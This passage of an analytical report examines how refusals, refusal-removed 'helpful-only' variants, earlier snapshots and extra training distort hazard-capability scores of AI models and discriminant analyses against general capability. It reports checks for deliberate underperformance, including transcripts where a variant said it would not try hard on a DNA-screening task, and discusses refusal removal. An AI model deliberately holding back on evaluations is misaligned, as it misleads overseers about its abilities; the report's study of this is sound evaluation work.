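Most researchers have none of these options and test the production model through a public account. They need no permission, the developer doesn't choose what they see, and their results describe a product that people use. But when they compare two releases, their results also reflect every change in the safeguards.

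A verified account can narrow the gap, as it seems to have done for GPT-5.6 Sol on Cybench. Daybreak Blue raised GPT-6 Astra's completion of tasks that require a demonstration attack from 2.4% to 92%. But such programmes loosen restrictions only for approved kinds of work. On a separate OpenAI test with a wider range of cyber requests, GPT-6 Astra fully completed only 3.5% of them with Daybreak Blue. A researcher with trusted access can measure more of the model's ability than the public can, but only as much as the developer's policy allows.

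## Does removing refusals leave the underlying ability unchanged?

When a production model refuses a hazard test, an elicited variant usually gives the best evidence of what the model can do. Using the variant's score this way assumes that it differs from the production model only in that it doesn't refuse. The assumption can fail in four ways. The variant may still refuse some requests or put less effort into them. It may have lost ability when the developer or tester altered it. Extra training in the hazard domain may have taught it things the production model can't do. And it may come from a snapshot saved before training was complete.

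Starting from the production model's true score (its score without refusals):

Variant's score = true score − points lost to leftover refusals − ability lost + ability added ± snapshot difference

Leftover refusals and lost ability make the hazard score too low, and added ability makes it too high. An earlier snapshot will usually score too low because most training adds ability, but some scores fall as training goes on. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, so a plausible score doesn't prove that the variant's ability matches that of the refusal-trained model.

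Evaluators can't easily check whether a variant with refusals removed has the same ability as the production model. They need tasks that both versions will attempt, but the production model refuses the tasks for which they needed the variant. They can compare the two on tasks that neither refuses, or use a scoring method that works even when the model would refuse to answer. Either way, they have to assume that the result carries over to the refused tasks.

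### Ability lost in making the variant

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models before and after removing their refusals. The models had between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The team measured hazard knowledge with WMDP, taking whichever of the four answer letters had the highest probability in the model's output, which gives an answer even if the model would have refused. They measured willingness as the share of openly dangerous requests that a model complied with, and general ability by having another AI model rate the answers to 100 harmless trivia questions.

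Some variants came from further training and others from directly editing the model's weights. Each cell below gives results for the original, the edited variant and one retrained variant, in that order.

| Model | WMDP biology score | Dangerous biology requests answered | Quality of trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 57 / 56 / 57% | 2 / 67 / 58% | 80 / 81 / 58% |
| Llama 8B | 73 / 74 / 73% | 0 / 98 / 73% | 93 / 92 / 70% |
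| Llama 70B (version 3.3) | 82 / 82 / 82% | 18 / 99 / 78% | 97 / 98 / 84% |
| Llama 405B | 85 / none / 85% | 3 / none / 80% | 97 / none / 92% |
| Qwen 7B | 75 / 74 / 75% | 43 / 99 / 98% | 93 / 93 / 88% |
| Qwen 72B | 84 / 84 / 84% | 21 / 98 / 92% | 97 / 97 / 89% |

Hazard knowledge changed by at most one point in every row, while willingness rose sharply. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safeguards on these models suppressed answers without removing knowledge.

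On trivia questions, the edited variants did about as well as the originals, but the retrained Llama 8B lost 23 points, even though its WMDP score stayed the same. It would probably do worse on a hazard test with written answers than the original would if the original never refused. A stable multiple-choice score is therefore weak evidence that a variant has kept all its abilities.

Larger Llama models lost less from retraining, and the 405B model dropped only 5 points. That is encouraging for tests of leading models, which are even larger. The trend is less clear in the Qwen family, where the 7B model lost 5 points and the 72B model lost 8, although 100 questions are too few to conclude much from that difference. Both families date from 2024.

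The range is similar for newer models. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares several recent open-weight models with their predecessors after refusal removal ("abliteration" is an informal name for one type of removal). Across 42 altered models, average capability changed by −4.2 to +0.9 percentage points.

Losses of this size are small compared with the distortion from refusals themselves. Dombrowski and colleagues estimated the help a malicious user could get from each model by multiplying its WMDP score by the share of dangerous requests it answered. The original Llama models score about 0.01 at 1B and 0.03 at 405B on this measure, so the much larger model looks barely more dangerous. The retrained variants score 0.33 and 0.68, so even imperfect variants reveal a trend that refusals had almost completely hidden. The measure is crude because WMDP's questions are milder than the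 dangerous requests, and a model may know less about what those requests ask for.

A loss of a few points matters more when two successive releases score almost the same. GPT-6.2 Astra's helpful-only variant scored 3 points below its predecessor's on DNA screening, and a slightly worse conversion to helpful-only could account for that gap. Such a loss would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in scores. When Anthropic updated the software that runs VCT, Claude Mythos 5's score rose from 0.56 to 0.59 and Claude Opus 5's fell from 0.59 to 0.55, which reversed their order even though neither model had changed.

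### Anthropic's doubts about its own variant

Specialists who probed Claude Mythos 5.1 for dangerous help used an earlier helpful-only snapshot. They found that it made over-optimistic plans and scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and tended to return to the same design however they phrased the request. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the final Mythos 5.1 but suspects they are somewhat worse in the helpful-only variant. It still considers the results relevant, though with modestly less confidence, and is working to close the gap in future tests.

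This suspicion matters for the comparison with Mythos 5. Biology specialists who had tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 equal to its predecessor or lower. But Mythos 5.1's median designs scored higher than Mythos 5's on an automated test of RNA sequence design, for which Anthropic used the final version. The tests measure different skills, so both results may be right. The same pattern would appear if Mythos 5.1 had improved but its helpful-only variant had lost more ability than Mythos 5's had. Anthropic doesn't publish a comparison that would distinguish between these explanations.

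### Leftover refusals

A variant can still refuse requests even if its name implies that it won't. Dombrowski's retrained Llama 405B failed to comply with 20% of the dangerous biology requests, and the retrained 1B model failed to comply with 42%. This doesn't affect the WMDP score, which is based on answer letters, but the models would leave many open questions on the same subjects unanswered.

However, some failures to comply are not refusals. Retraining was meant to raise compliance, but it lowered the smallest Qwen model's compliance from 74% to 51%. The model's WMDP biology score also fell from 51% to 45% and its trivia quality from 69% to 55%, so it may have become worse at producing a usable answer. An evaluator who treated all the missing answers as leftover refusals would overestimate the original model's tendency to refuse and underestimate how much retraining had damaged its abilities.

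Developers have better tools and tend to get refusals much closer to zero. Anthropic checked 2,440 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of Mythos 5, including 1,700 from the helpful-only variant's biology tests. Another Claude model rated each transcript for signs of refusal, deliberate errors or low effort, and a researcher reviewed the nine it flagged most strongly. In six, the variant considered refusing but decided to do the task properly. In two, both on the DNA-screening task, it wrote in its reasoning that it would not try too hard to get past the screening. In the ninth, a model declined to use a shortcut that would have inflated its benchmark result.

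The eight transcripts are less than 0.5% of the helpful-only variant's 1,700, and considering a refusal doesn't lower the score if the model then does the work. Anthropic couldn't tell whether even the two half-hearted answers were worse than usual, because successful designs involve a similar trade-off. But both came from the same task, so the effect could be larger on that task than overall. The check also relied mainly on what the model wrote, so it could have missed reduced effort that the model never mentioned.

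Anthropic gives three reasons to think that leftover reluctance had little effect on its conclusions. It found no case in which hesitation clearly led to a refusal or a materially worse answer. The variant usually points out the weaknesses of its own work, so a specialist would notice any reluctance and could overcome it. And several of the most important tests involve harmless tasks, where reluctance would not arise. The second reason applies to tests run by people but not to automated ones, where the software records a weak answer without following up. The third supports Anthropic's decision about safeguards more than it supports any particular hazard score.

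In a broader test, the same variant largely kept the original's behaviour in situations unrelated to misuse. One notable change was that it often said an AI should not help with a harmful request, then helped anyway. Removing refusals had changed the model's actions more than its stated views, which may explain why traces of reluctance kept appearing in its reasoning.

Anthropic checked 500 biology transcripts from the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 and 300 cyber transcripts from the ordinary version. None scored above 1 out of 10 for holding back. One helpful-only run broke down into gibberish after a malformed command, which would lower a score even though the model was not holding back.

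Leftover refusals distort a comparison more when their frequency differs between generations, as *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* found it did. Depending on the type of removal, the newer models gave on average about 20 more refusals than their predecessors on one set of prompts, or about 4 fewer. Two variants with the same label can therefore differ in how often they still refuse.

### Earlier snapshots

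Red teaming and human trials take longer than automated tests, so developers often start them before the model is finished. For Mythos 5, Anthropic had no direct comparison between the early snapshot and the final model. It had firmer evidence for the older Claude Opus 4.6. According to that model's system card, Anthropic ran automated hazard tests on several snapshots, including the final one and several helpful-only versions, and concluded from the scores that the snapshot used for red teaming had comparable dangerous abilities.

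The same card reports the highest score from any snapshot for each automated hazard test, so readers can't tell how well the variants preserve the model's ability. If a helpful-only version had lost ability on one test, the published score could come from the final version, and readers would not see the loss.

Anthropic also looked for abilities that seemed to decline during Opus 4.6's training. Among roughly 200 tasks tested on at least two snapshots, eight showed a clear drop from an earlier snapshot to a later one:

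- On three tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the later snapshots refused often. The helpful-only snapshot didn't refuse these tasks and scored highly.
- On two others in the same area, refusals were rare but performance still fell. Anthropic had no clear explanation and suspected harmless variation in behaviour.
- Two AI research tasks were close to their maximum score and open to shortcuts.
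- One cyber task suffered from a quirk that disappeared when the model could work with more text at once.

On the three refused tasks, the variant revealed an ability that refusals had hidden. But an earlier snapshot can also score too high. On the two tasks with unexplained drops, a result published from the early version alone would have overstated what the released model could do.

Alongside this comparison, another Claude model rated 1,000 transcripts from two partly trained snapshots, the final model, and a helpful-only snapshot. Researchers reviewed every transcript with any sign of deliberate underperformance and found no explicit case. Anthropic cautions that this check could miss subtle underperformance if the model never stated its intention.

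Anthropic also suppressed the internal activity associated with refusal in Opus 4.6 while the model answered questions about laboratory protocols and DNA cloning. Scores did not change significantly, so refusal-related activity was not noticeably lowering them, and suppressing it did no detectable damage. Both tests cover ordinary biology, so the result may not extend to questions the model would refuse.

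### Ability added by extra training

*Willing but Unable* (2026), a study of models that write code, concludes that removing refusals only makes available the ability a model already has. Once refusals were close to zero, success on a sensitive security task depended on model size. On one test, the 14-billion-parameter version beat the 7-billion version by about 7 points.

Extra training in a hazard domain is different because it can raise a score above anything the production model could achieve. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) estimated how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They compared a version without refusals with versions that had also received extra training in biology or cybersecurity. The version without refusals complied with almost all unsafe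 prompts and kept its score on GPQA, a graduate-level science test.

In biology, the scores rose partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. Refusals had the largest effect on a set of long written questions about biological threats, where the original model scored about zero because it always refused and the fully trained variant passed the expert baseline of roughly 20%. On the other three biology tests in OpenAI's own set, the original rarely refused, so removing refusals can explain little of any gain there. Better use of a web browser accounted for much of the remaining improvement. A variant with web access can also outscore a production model without it just because it can look things up.

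The original model never refused the cyber tests, so any gain on them reflects added skill rather than fewer refusals. The extra training slightly improved scores on professional-level hacking challenges, but the gain was within the range of chance. Other methods of eliciting ability added no more than 4 points. On the simulated networks, every version scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures came from general problems such as poor time management, which narrow cyber training did little to fix.

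Extra training can also contaminate a benchmark. The biology variant's training data included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, so its score on those questions would partly reflect memorization. Wallace and colleagues left out the cyber variant's results on two sets of challenges for the same reason.

Testing a variant with added skill makes sense for an open-weight model, since outsiders can train the model further after its release. It also makes a low result more reassuring, because added skill can only raise the score, whereas leftover refusals could explain a low score from an ordinary helpful-only variant. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that even the specially trained versions did not reach the company's High danger level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity.

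Extra training that raises scores also skews comparisons between models if only some of them receive it. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss extra training but tested rival open-weight models without it, and they acknowledge that this understates the rivals' worst-case capabilities. A developer that gave such training only to its newest release would create a similar false gain between generations.

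### Why a loss in one domain matters more

For discriminant analysis, the size of an error matters less than whether it affects hazard scores and general capability equally. Suppose an analyst predicts hazard scores from general capability, and each extra point of general capability adds b points to the prediction. If making a variant changes its hazard score by h and its general score by g, the gap between its actual and predicted hazard scores changes by:

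h − bg

With b equal to 1, a variant that loses 4 points on both kinds of test still matches its predicted hazard score, but one that loses 8 points on the hazard test and none elsewhere falls 8 points short. That shortfall looks like a real dissociation, as if the developer had removed dangerous knowledge. Added skill in one domain instead makes the model seem unusually dangerous for its general ability.

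Even a loss that affects all abilities equally cancels out only if both scores come from the same variant. If the hazard score comes from a helpful-only variant and the general score from the production model, the general score doesn't fall, and the whole 4-point loss appears as a gap between the two scores. The published results for Mythos 5 combine variants in this way.

Dombrowski's results include uneven losses. The variants with the longest further training changed as follows:

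| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | WMDP cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B (version 3.3) | 82% to 81% | 65% to 61% | 57% to 54% |
| Qwen 32B | 81% to 80% | 61% to 57% | 61% to 53% |
| Qwen 72B | 84% to 80% | 64% to 60% | 63% to 54% |

One variant of Qwen 32B scored 1 point lower than the original in biology and 8 points lower in cybersecurity. WMDP has about 2,000 cybersecurity questions, so chance is unlikely to explain the 8-point drop. An analyst who had only this variant would conclude that the model was 27 points better at biology than at cybersecurity, when the original's lead was 20 points. The edited variant scored 81% in biology and 62% in cybersecurity, almost the same as the original, so the extra gap came from the way the team made the first variant.

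Ordinary benchmarks can reveal broad damage from removing refusals, such as the drop in trivia quality, but a variant could keep its GPQA score and still lose ability in one hazard domain.

Removing refusals from both models in the same way reduces the risk. OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biology-related training data for gpt-oss and wanted to know whether this had made the model worse at biology. It chose o4-mini for comparison because the two models had similar general scores and o4-mini's training data had not had the same cuts. Wallace and colleagues gave o4-mini the same training against refusals before comparing the two, and found that gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would suggest. If they had removed refusals only from gpt-oss, o4-mini's refusals could have hidden a loss of biological knowledge in gpt-oss.

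## How can refusals create or hide a gap between hazard scores and general capability?

In discriminant analysis, a low correlation between hazard scores and general capability suggests that the hazard test measures something distinct from general capability. Refusals can create a gap between the two by lowering that correlation, or hide one by raising it.

### The Safetywashing method

The standard version of this analysis comes from Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*. Their title is a name for passing off ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, and they wanted to know which safety benchmarks make that easy. The method has three steps:

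1. Run a set of models on ordinary benchmarks. Ren's team used 12, including the general knowledge exam MMLU, the medical exam MedQA and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They rescaled each benchmark's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that no test counts for more just because its scores are more spread out.
2. Find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the rescaled scores on which the models differ most. A model's value on this component is its capability score.
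3. Compute Spearman's correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark. It compares two rank orders and runs from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical).

The first principal component captured 71% of the variation among 26 chat models and 78% among 27 base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. Capability scores for the chat models ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

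Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.40 as low. For comparison, they note that the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82. Pairs of ordinary AI benchmarks correlated at 0.68 on average among the chat models.

For the chat models, general capability correlated with WMDP accuracy at 0.88 in biology, 0.81 in chemistry and 0.86 in cybersecurity. The published figures are negative because Ren's team reversed the WMDP scores so that higher meant safer. Training compute predicted WMDP accuracy about as well.

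WMDP tracked the capability score as closely as the tests that make up that score. MedQA correlated with the score at 0.90, MMLU at 0.83 and the mathematics test MATH at 0.62, and these three had the advantage of being part of it. WMDP therefore ranked these models much as another general exam would. Ren and colleagues, who were asking about safetywashing, drew a different lesson, which was that a developer could not use WMDP to present a capability gain as a safety gain, because more capable models looked more dangerous on it.

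### Models that could hardly refuse

The WMDP result is now mainly of historical interest. It covers 26 chat models from 2023 and 2024, all with downloadable weights, from families such as Llama 2, Llama 3, Falcon and Qwen 1.5. Ren's team left closed models out of the main analysis partly because they could not easily obtain log probabilities, which measure how likely a model is to give each possible answer.

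They ran most of their tests with lm-eval-harness, a software library that commonly scores multiple-choice questions from these probabilities. If they scored WMDP this way, as seems likely, the models could not have refused, because the software picked the most probable option without having them write a reply.

Their results for base models are a useful check because these models have had no refusal training. In the table below, a positive correlation means that more capable models gave more dangerous results.

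| Test | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, all subjects | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| HarmBench, openly harmful requests | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| HarmBench, biological and chemical requests only | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| CyberSecEval 2, requests for help with cyberattacks | 0.20 | −0.40 |

The correlation between WMDP scores and general capability is almost the same for both kinds of model. On the other tests, which depend on whether the model complies with a request, the correlation nearly vanishes or changes sign among chat models. Refusal is the obvious candidate for explaining this difference, though it may not explain all of it, because chat training does more than teach refusal. The near-zero correlation on biological and chemical requests doesn't show that chat models' knowledge is unrelated to general capability, since the same models' WMDP scores do correlate with it.

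Ren and colleagues recommend rechecking these correlations as developers adopt new training methods, including refusal training. A later paper, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), supports this advice. It analysed eight safety benchmarks on 134 models and found that a single underlying trait explained only 47% of the variation, while three traits, one of them refusal, explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones in a test of over-caution. Models therefore differ in strictness in a way that a single scale of safety or ability doesn't capture.

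Desai and colleagues found that how strictly a model refuses is hard to measure consistently. Benchmarks that claim to measure the same capability ranked the models tested similarly, but benchmarks labelled as measuring refusal often had correlations near or below zero with one another. They caution that refusal may have several distinct components, so the low correlations don't necessarily mean the benchmarks are poor.

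### A false gap

A hypothetical example shows how refusals can make a hazard test look independent of general capability. Five models have general capability scores from 40 to 80, and their true hazard accuracy rises by 0.8 points for each point of general capability. Each model refuses some share of the questions regardless of difficulty, and each refusal scores zero.

| Model | General capability | True hazard accuracy | Refusal rate | Observed hazard score |
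|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 0% | 30.0 |
| B | 50 | 38 | 5% | 36.1 |
| C | 60 | 46 | 20% | 36.8 |
| D | 70 | 54 | 60% | 21.6 |
| E | 80 | 62 | 30% | 43.4 |

The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely points follow a straight line, is 1 for the true accuracies and 0.24 for the observed scores. Spearman's correlation falls from 1 to 0.40, which is Ren's boundary for a low correlation. An analyst would probably conclude that the test measures something largely separate from general capability. Model D scores 32 points below its true accuracy, so it would look as if its developer had removed dangerous knowledge.

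Model D causes most of the drop in correlation. Without it, the Pearson correlation is 0.97. But the fitted line through the other four models rises by only 0.31 hazard points for each point of general capability, when the true figure is 0.8. Refusals can therefore distort hazard scores even when the correlation is high.

If all five models refused 30% of the questions, the correlation would stay at exactly 1 and the slope would fall to 0.56. Refusals weaken the correlation only when the refusal rate differs between models, but they flatten the slope even when all models refuse at the same rate.

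### A hidden gap

Refusals can also make hazardous knowledge and general capability appear to move together when they are unrelated. In the next example, general capability doubles over five releases while the developer keeps hazardous knowledge constant, perhaps by filtering the training data. The developer also gradually relaxes the models' refusals over those releases.

| Model | General capability | True hazard accuracy | Refusal rate | Observed hazard score |
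|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 60% | 16 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 45% | 22 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 30% | 28 |
| D | 70 | 40 | 15% | 34 |
| E | 80 | 40 | 0% | 40 |

The developer has made the models much more useful without making them more knowledgeable about weapons, which is a valuable dissociation. The observed scores hide it because they correlate perfectly with general capability. An analyst would wrongly conclude from them that hazardous ability had more than doubled and that the hazard test was redundant.

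The effect doesn't require refusal rates to fall in even steps, which they rarely do. If the five rates were 60%, 30%, 45%, 10% and 0%, the correlation would still be 0.90.

Both examples follow from one relation. Let T be the true hazard accuracy and r the refusal rate. For a small increase in general capability:

Observed slope = (1 − r) × true slope − T × (change in r per point of general capability)

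The first term shrinks the real trend, and the second adds a false trend that runs opposite to the trend in refusals and grows with the model's accuracy. In the example with constant knowledge, the true slope is zero and refusals fall by 0.015 for each point of general capability, so the fall in refusals alone produces an observed slope of 40 × 0.015 = 0.6.

The same relation gives the rise in refusals that would completely hide a real increase. For a model with a true accuracy of 50%, a refusal rate of 20% and a true slope of 0.8, the observed slope is zero if refusals rise by about 13 percentage points for every 10 points of general capability. Changes of that size are realistic. On BioTIER, a set of openly dangerous prompts, refusals rose by more than 30 points between Google's Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 models, although these rates don't carry over directly to a hazard test.

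### Panels that mix versions

Analysts often have production scores for older models and helpful-only scores for newer ones. SecureBio, for example, tested GPT-5.5 with its learned refusals in place but had a helpful-only variant of GPT-5.6 Sol. Older production scores stay in the record after testers gain better access, so a long series can easily contain both kinds of score.

Suppose the true accuracies of models A to E are 30, 38, 46, 54 and 62, as in the example of a false gap, and every production model refuses 40% of the questions. If the analyst has production scores for A, B and C but helpful-only scores for D and E, the observed scores are 18, 22.8, 27.6, 54 and 62.

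The score rises by 26 points from C to D, although the true gain is 8. A line through the three older models predicts 32 for D and 37 for E. Both newer models score more than 20 points higher than that, so they appear to have become unusually capable of dangerous tasks. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed that differences between versions can be even larger on a real task.

This problem does not show up in the correlations. The Pearson correlation is 0.95, and the Spearman correlation is exactly 1, because the mixture exaggerated the differences without changing the order. The opposite mixture, with helpful-only scores for the older models and a production score for the newest, would produce a false decline. This mixture arises when an outsider tests a model on release day and compares the result with figures from the developer's earlier publications.

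Inconsistent sources can also distort general capability scores. *Safety, or Just Capability?* first used MMLU scores from the models' providers, then put them on a common basis. MMLU's loading on the panel's first principal component, which measures how closely the two move together, rose from 0.42 to 0.74. Refusals may have played no part in this increase.

Running every model through the same software removes some of these inconsistencies. SecureBio does this for its public dashboard, using identical configurations for each evaluation. But two models can refuse at very different rates under identical settings, so standardising the procedure doesn't make their scores equally good measures of ability.

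The same applies to SecureBio's combined score, the Bio Capabilities Index. Combining benchmarks can reduce the effect of a problem that affects only one of them, but a model that refuses to answer questions on most of them will have a low index whatever its ability.

### Small panels and shared trends

A correlation from five models is a very imprecise estimate, even if none of them refuses. For the correlation of 0.24 in the first example, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from −0.81 to 0.93. For Ren's result on WMDP biology, with 26 models, it runs from about 0.74 to 0.94. The real uncertainty in Ren's result is greater, because eight of the 26 are Qwen 1.5 models of different sizes and so are far from independent.

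*One Capability or Many?* (2026), which studies whether tests of economically useful work measure anything beyond general capability, sets a much higher standard. It keeps only benchmarks that have scores for more than 100 models in common with every other benchmark, so the standard error of each correlation stays below about 0.1. Few hazard tests could meet that standard, because they are expensive to run and one developer's sequence of releases may contain fewer than ten models.

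*Safety, or Just Capability?* reports a misleading result from an early, smaller panel of models. Models that did well on R-Judge, which tests whether a model recognises unsafe behaviour, seemed to do badly on AgentHarm, which tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. This apparent trade-off disappeared in a panel of 18 models.

Comparisons across generations have another weakness that adding more models would not fix. *One Capability or Many?* finds that a single component explains 79% of the variation in its scores, but notes that this is equally consistent with one underlying capability and with several that improve together over time.

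If developers add more biology papers to the training data and also improve reasoning in each release, virology scores and general scores will rise together, even if neither improvement depends on the other. The correlation would break down as soon as a developer changed one without the other. A high correlation across past generations is therefore weak evidence that a hazard test will stay redundant with general capability tests.

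### Refusals in the general capability score

So far we have assumed that refusals don't affect the general capability score. That is a reasonable approximation for most models, but some ordinary benchmarks contain biology, chemistry and computer security questions that a cautious model will refuse or its classifiers will block. Claude Fable 5 is the clearest example.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that refusals mainly affected four general benchmarks: GPQA, MMLU Pro and MMMU, which are academic exams, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fallback to Claude Opus 4.8 on 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, and 9% of those in its own test of factual knowledge.

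A broad index dilutes these effects. Vals AI has published two sets of general index scores for three Claude models, one that includes the fallback models' answers and one that counts every such answer as a failure.

| Model | Vals Index, fallback included | Vals Index, fallback counted as failure | Terminal-Bench 2.1, by the same two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 75.1% | 74.9% | Not given |
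| Claude Opus 5 | 74.8% | 74.5% | 84.6% and 81.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.9% | 66.9% | 85.0% and 79.0% |

The figures for Opus 5 come from Vals AI (2026) and those for Fable 5.1 from Vals AI's page on that model. Only differences within a row are safe to compare. The index seems to have changed between launches, since Vals AI's page for Fable 5 now shows an overall accuracy of 66.5%.

No model lost more than about 1 point on the index, although Fable 5.1 lost 6 on Terminal-Bench. The distortion is therefore usually small compared with the distortion in a hazard score, but it differs between models, and the newest of the three lost the most. It is large enough to matter when an analyst is looking at a change of 1 or 2 points in general capability.

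Fallbacks also have little effect on measured gains on a broad general test. Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, about 7 points above Opus 4.8, with 9% of questions falling back. If the classifiers flagged questions regardless of difficulty, the lead would have been about 7.7 points without fallbacks. On a virology test where almost every question fell back, fallbacks would have removed nearly the whole lead, and Fable 5 would appear to have improved in general ability but not in virology.

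The effect can be much larger if the analyst measures general capability with a single science exam. On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 drops from 93.2% to 55.6% if every refusal counts as a failure. Suppose that refusals also lower its score on a hazard test by 40 points, and that each point of general capability predicts 0.8 points of hazard score. With the Vals Index as the general measure, Fable 5 falls almost 40 points short of its predicted hazard score. With GPQA, refusals also lower the prediction by 30 points, so the shortfall is only 10 points.

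The choice of general measure can therefore determine whether the same refusals appear to create a gap between hazard scores and general capability. The model seems to lack dangerous knowledge when its hazard score is compared with a broad index, but seems mediocre on both measures when the comparison is a science exam. Neither description fits Fable 5, which did very well on the GPQA questions it answered itself.

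Refusals can also lower Ren's capability score, because it includes MedQA, on which they reduced Fable 5's result by 17 points. If scores in the panel had a standard deviation of 15 points and all 12 tests had equal weight, this would reduce the capability score by about 0.3, which is negligible on a scale from −7.6 to 4.9. The effect would be larger in a panel of current models. Most of them do very well on MedQA, so their scores lie close together, and rescaling would turn a 17-point drop into an extreme value.

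In agentic tests, a model may also lose a task partway through. The Batch's *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes results on Agents' Last Exam, a general test of long tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, 1 point behind GPT-5.5. On tasks that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%. The combined pass rate was 22.0%, 2 points behind GPT-5.5. The article puts the share of refused tasks at about 35%, but these pass rates imply that diverted tasks were only about 15% of the tasks in the combined score, so the figures may cover different sets of tasks.

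### The VCT scores of Claude models

Anthropic has published VCT scores for a series of Claude models, so these scores are a good test of how much an outside analyst can learn. The table lists the models roughly in order of release. Anthropic later updated the software that runs VCT, and the last column gives the scores from the new version.

| Model | Version tested | Original software | Updated software |
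|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Not stated | 0.57 | None |
| Opus 4.7 | Not stated | 0.50 | None |
| Opus 4.8 | Not stated | 0.47 | None |
| Mythos 5 | Earlier helpful-only snapshot | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Opus 5 | Highest score from any snapshot, including helpful-only | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Mythos 5.1 | Unclear | None | 0.58 |

The first three scores appear together in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8, whose section on biological tests doesn't specify the snapshot. The rule for Opus 5 comes from Anthropic's card for that model. This rule gives Opus 5 an advantage when scores are compared in a series. If three snapshots were equally able, the best of their scores would on average be about 0.85 standard errors above their true level by chance.

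The scores seem to show small declines in virology. Opus 4.8 scored 3 points below Opus 4.7, and Mythos 5 scored 1 point below Mythos Preview. General capability rose between the two Mythos models. Anthropic estimates 158.9 for the best snapshot of Mythos Preview and 161.3 for Mythos 5 on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An analyst could conclude that general capability rose while virology capability did not improve.

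The evidence is too weak for that. The uncertainty ranges of the two general scores overlap widely (156.2 to 162.8 and 157.3 to 165.4). If Anthropic uses all 322 VCT questions, the two Mythos models' scores differ by a handful of questions, and those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 by about ten.

Refusals don't obviously explain the Opus decline either. Opus 4.8 seems to have refused somewhat less than Opus 4.7 on RefusalBench, which would, if anything, have raised its score. This is only weak evidence, because the public models on RefusalBench may have had filters that were absent from Anthropic's own tests.

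The software update gives a better idea of how far small score differences can be trusted. Anthropic changed the test so that newer models could use their extended reasoning and effort settings. The change reversed the order of Opus 5 and Mythos 5 and shifted the difference between them by 7 points, more than twice the decline from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful when it judges danger.

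The change from the original to the updated VCT scores would matter a great deal in a discriminant analysis. Anthropic regards Mythos 5 as more capable in biology than Opus 5, partly because of a trial in which each model had to plan and run a protein-design project by itself. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, while an early snapshot of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one attempt and none in the other. The original VCT scores therefore gave the weaker model the higher hazard score, which looks like a dissociation between hazard and general capability. The updated scores removed it. Refusals may have had nothing to do with the change. The software may not be the whole explanation, though, because Anthropic doesn't state whether the updated run used the same snapshot of Opus 5 that had produced the highest score before.

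Other tests in the same cards show that scores can drop unexpectedly for reasons besides refusal. On the DNA-screening task, Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic attributes the stronger model's zero mainly to a grading script that wrongly penalised a reasonable approach, though refusals could have produced the same score. On one of the long virology tasks, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, compared with 0.81 for Mythos Preview, because it gave shorter answers that skipped steps the grading scheme rewards.

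Opus 4.8 scored 0.47 and Mythos Preview scored 0.57. Refusals could explain the whole 10-point difference only if Opus 4.8 refused about 18% more of the questions than Mythos Preview did, assuming equal ability and refusals unrelated to difficulty. This can't be ruled out because Anthropic doesn't publish refusal rates for these runs.

But Opus 4.8 also scored lower than Mythos Preview on seven of nine general life science tests, tied on one and scored higher on one, so a real difference in biological knowledge probably explains much of the gap. Anthropic considers Opus 4.8 the weaker model overall, too. The VCT gap is therefore in the direction expected from general capability, and gives no reason to think the test measures something separate from it.

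## How can evaluators separate refusal effects from real differences?

A hazard score can fall below what a model's general capability predicts for reasons other than refusal. The developer may have kept hazardous material out of the training data or removed the knowledge afterwards. The model may hold back without openly refusing, or its answers may be too short for the grading scheme. An evaluator who ignores these possibilities will overestimate the effect of refusals.

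### Low scores without refusals

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material related to hazardous biology. Their stronger filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, which removed about 8% of the main training set. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and no chat training. For one of the hazard tests, based on WMDP's biology questions, the team compared the probabilities each model assigned to the possible answers, so the models could not refuse to answer.

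The filtered models scored near chance on this test and showed no overall loss on general tests outside biology. The gap between these results is real because the models never learned the material.

The team also found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the original WMDP biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. A model with no relevant knowledge can therefore score well above chance, so an evaluator who uses the original questions may underestimate how much knowledge a filtered model has lost.

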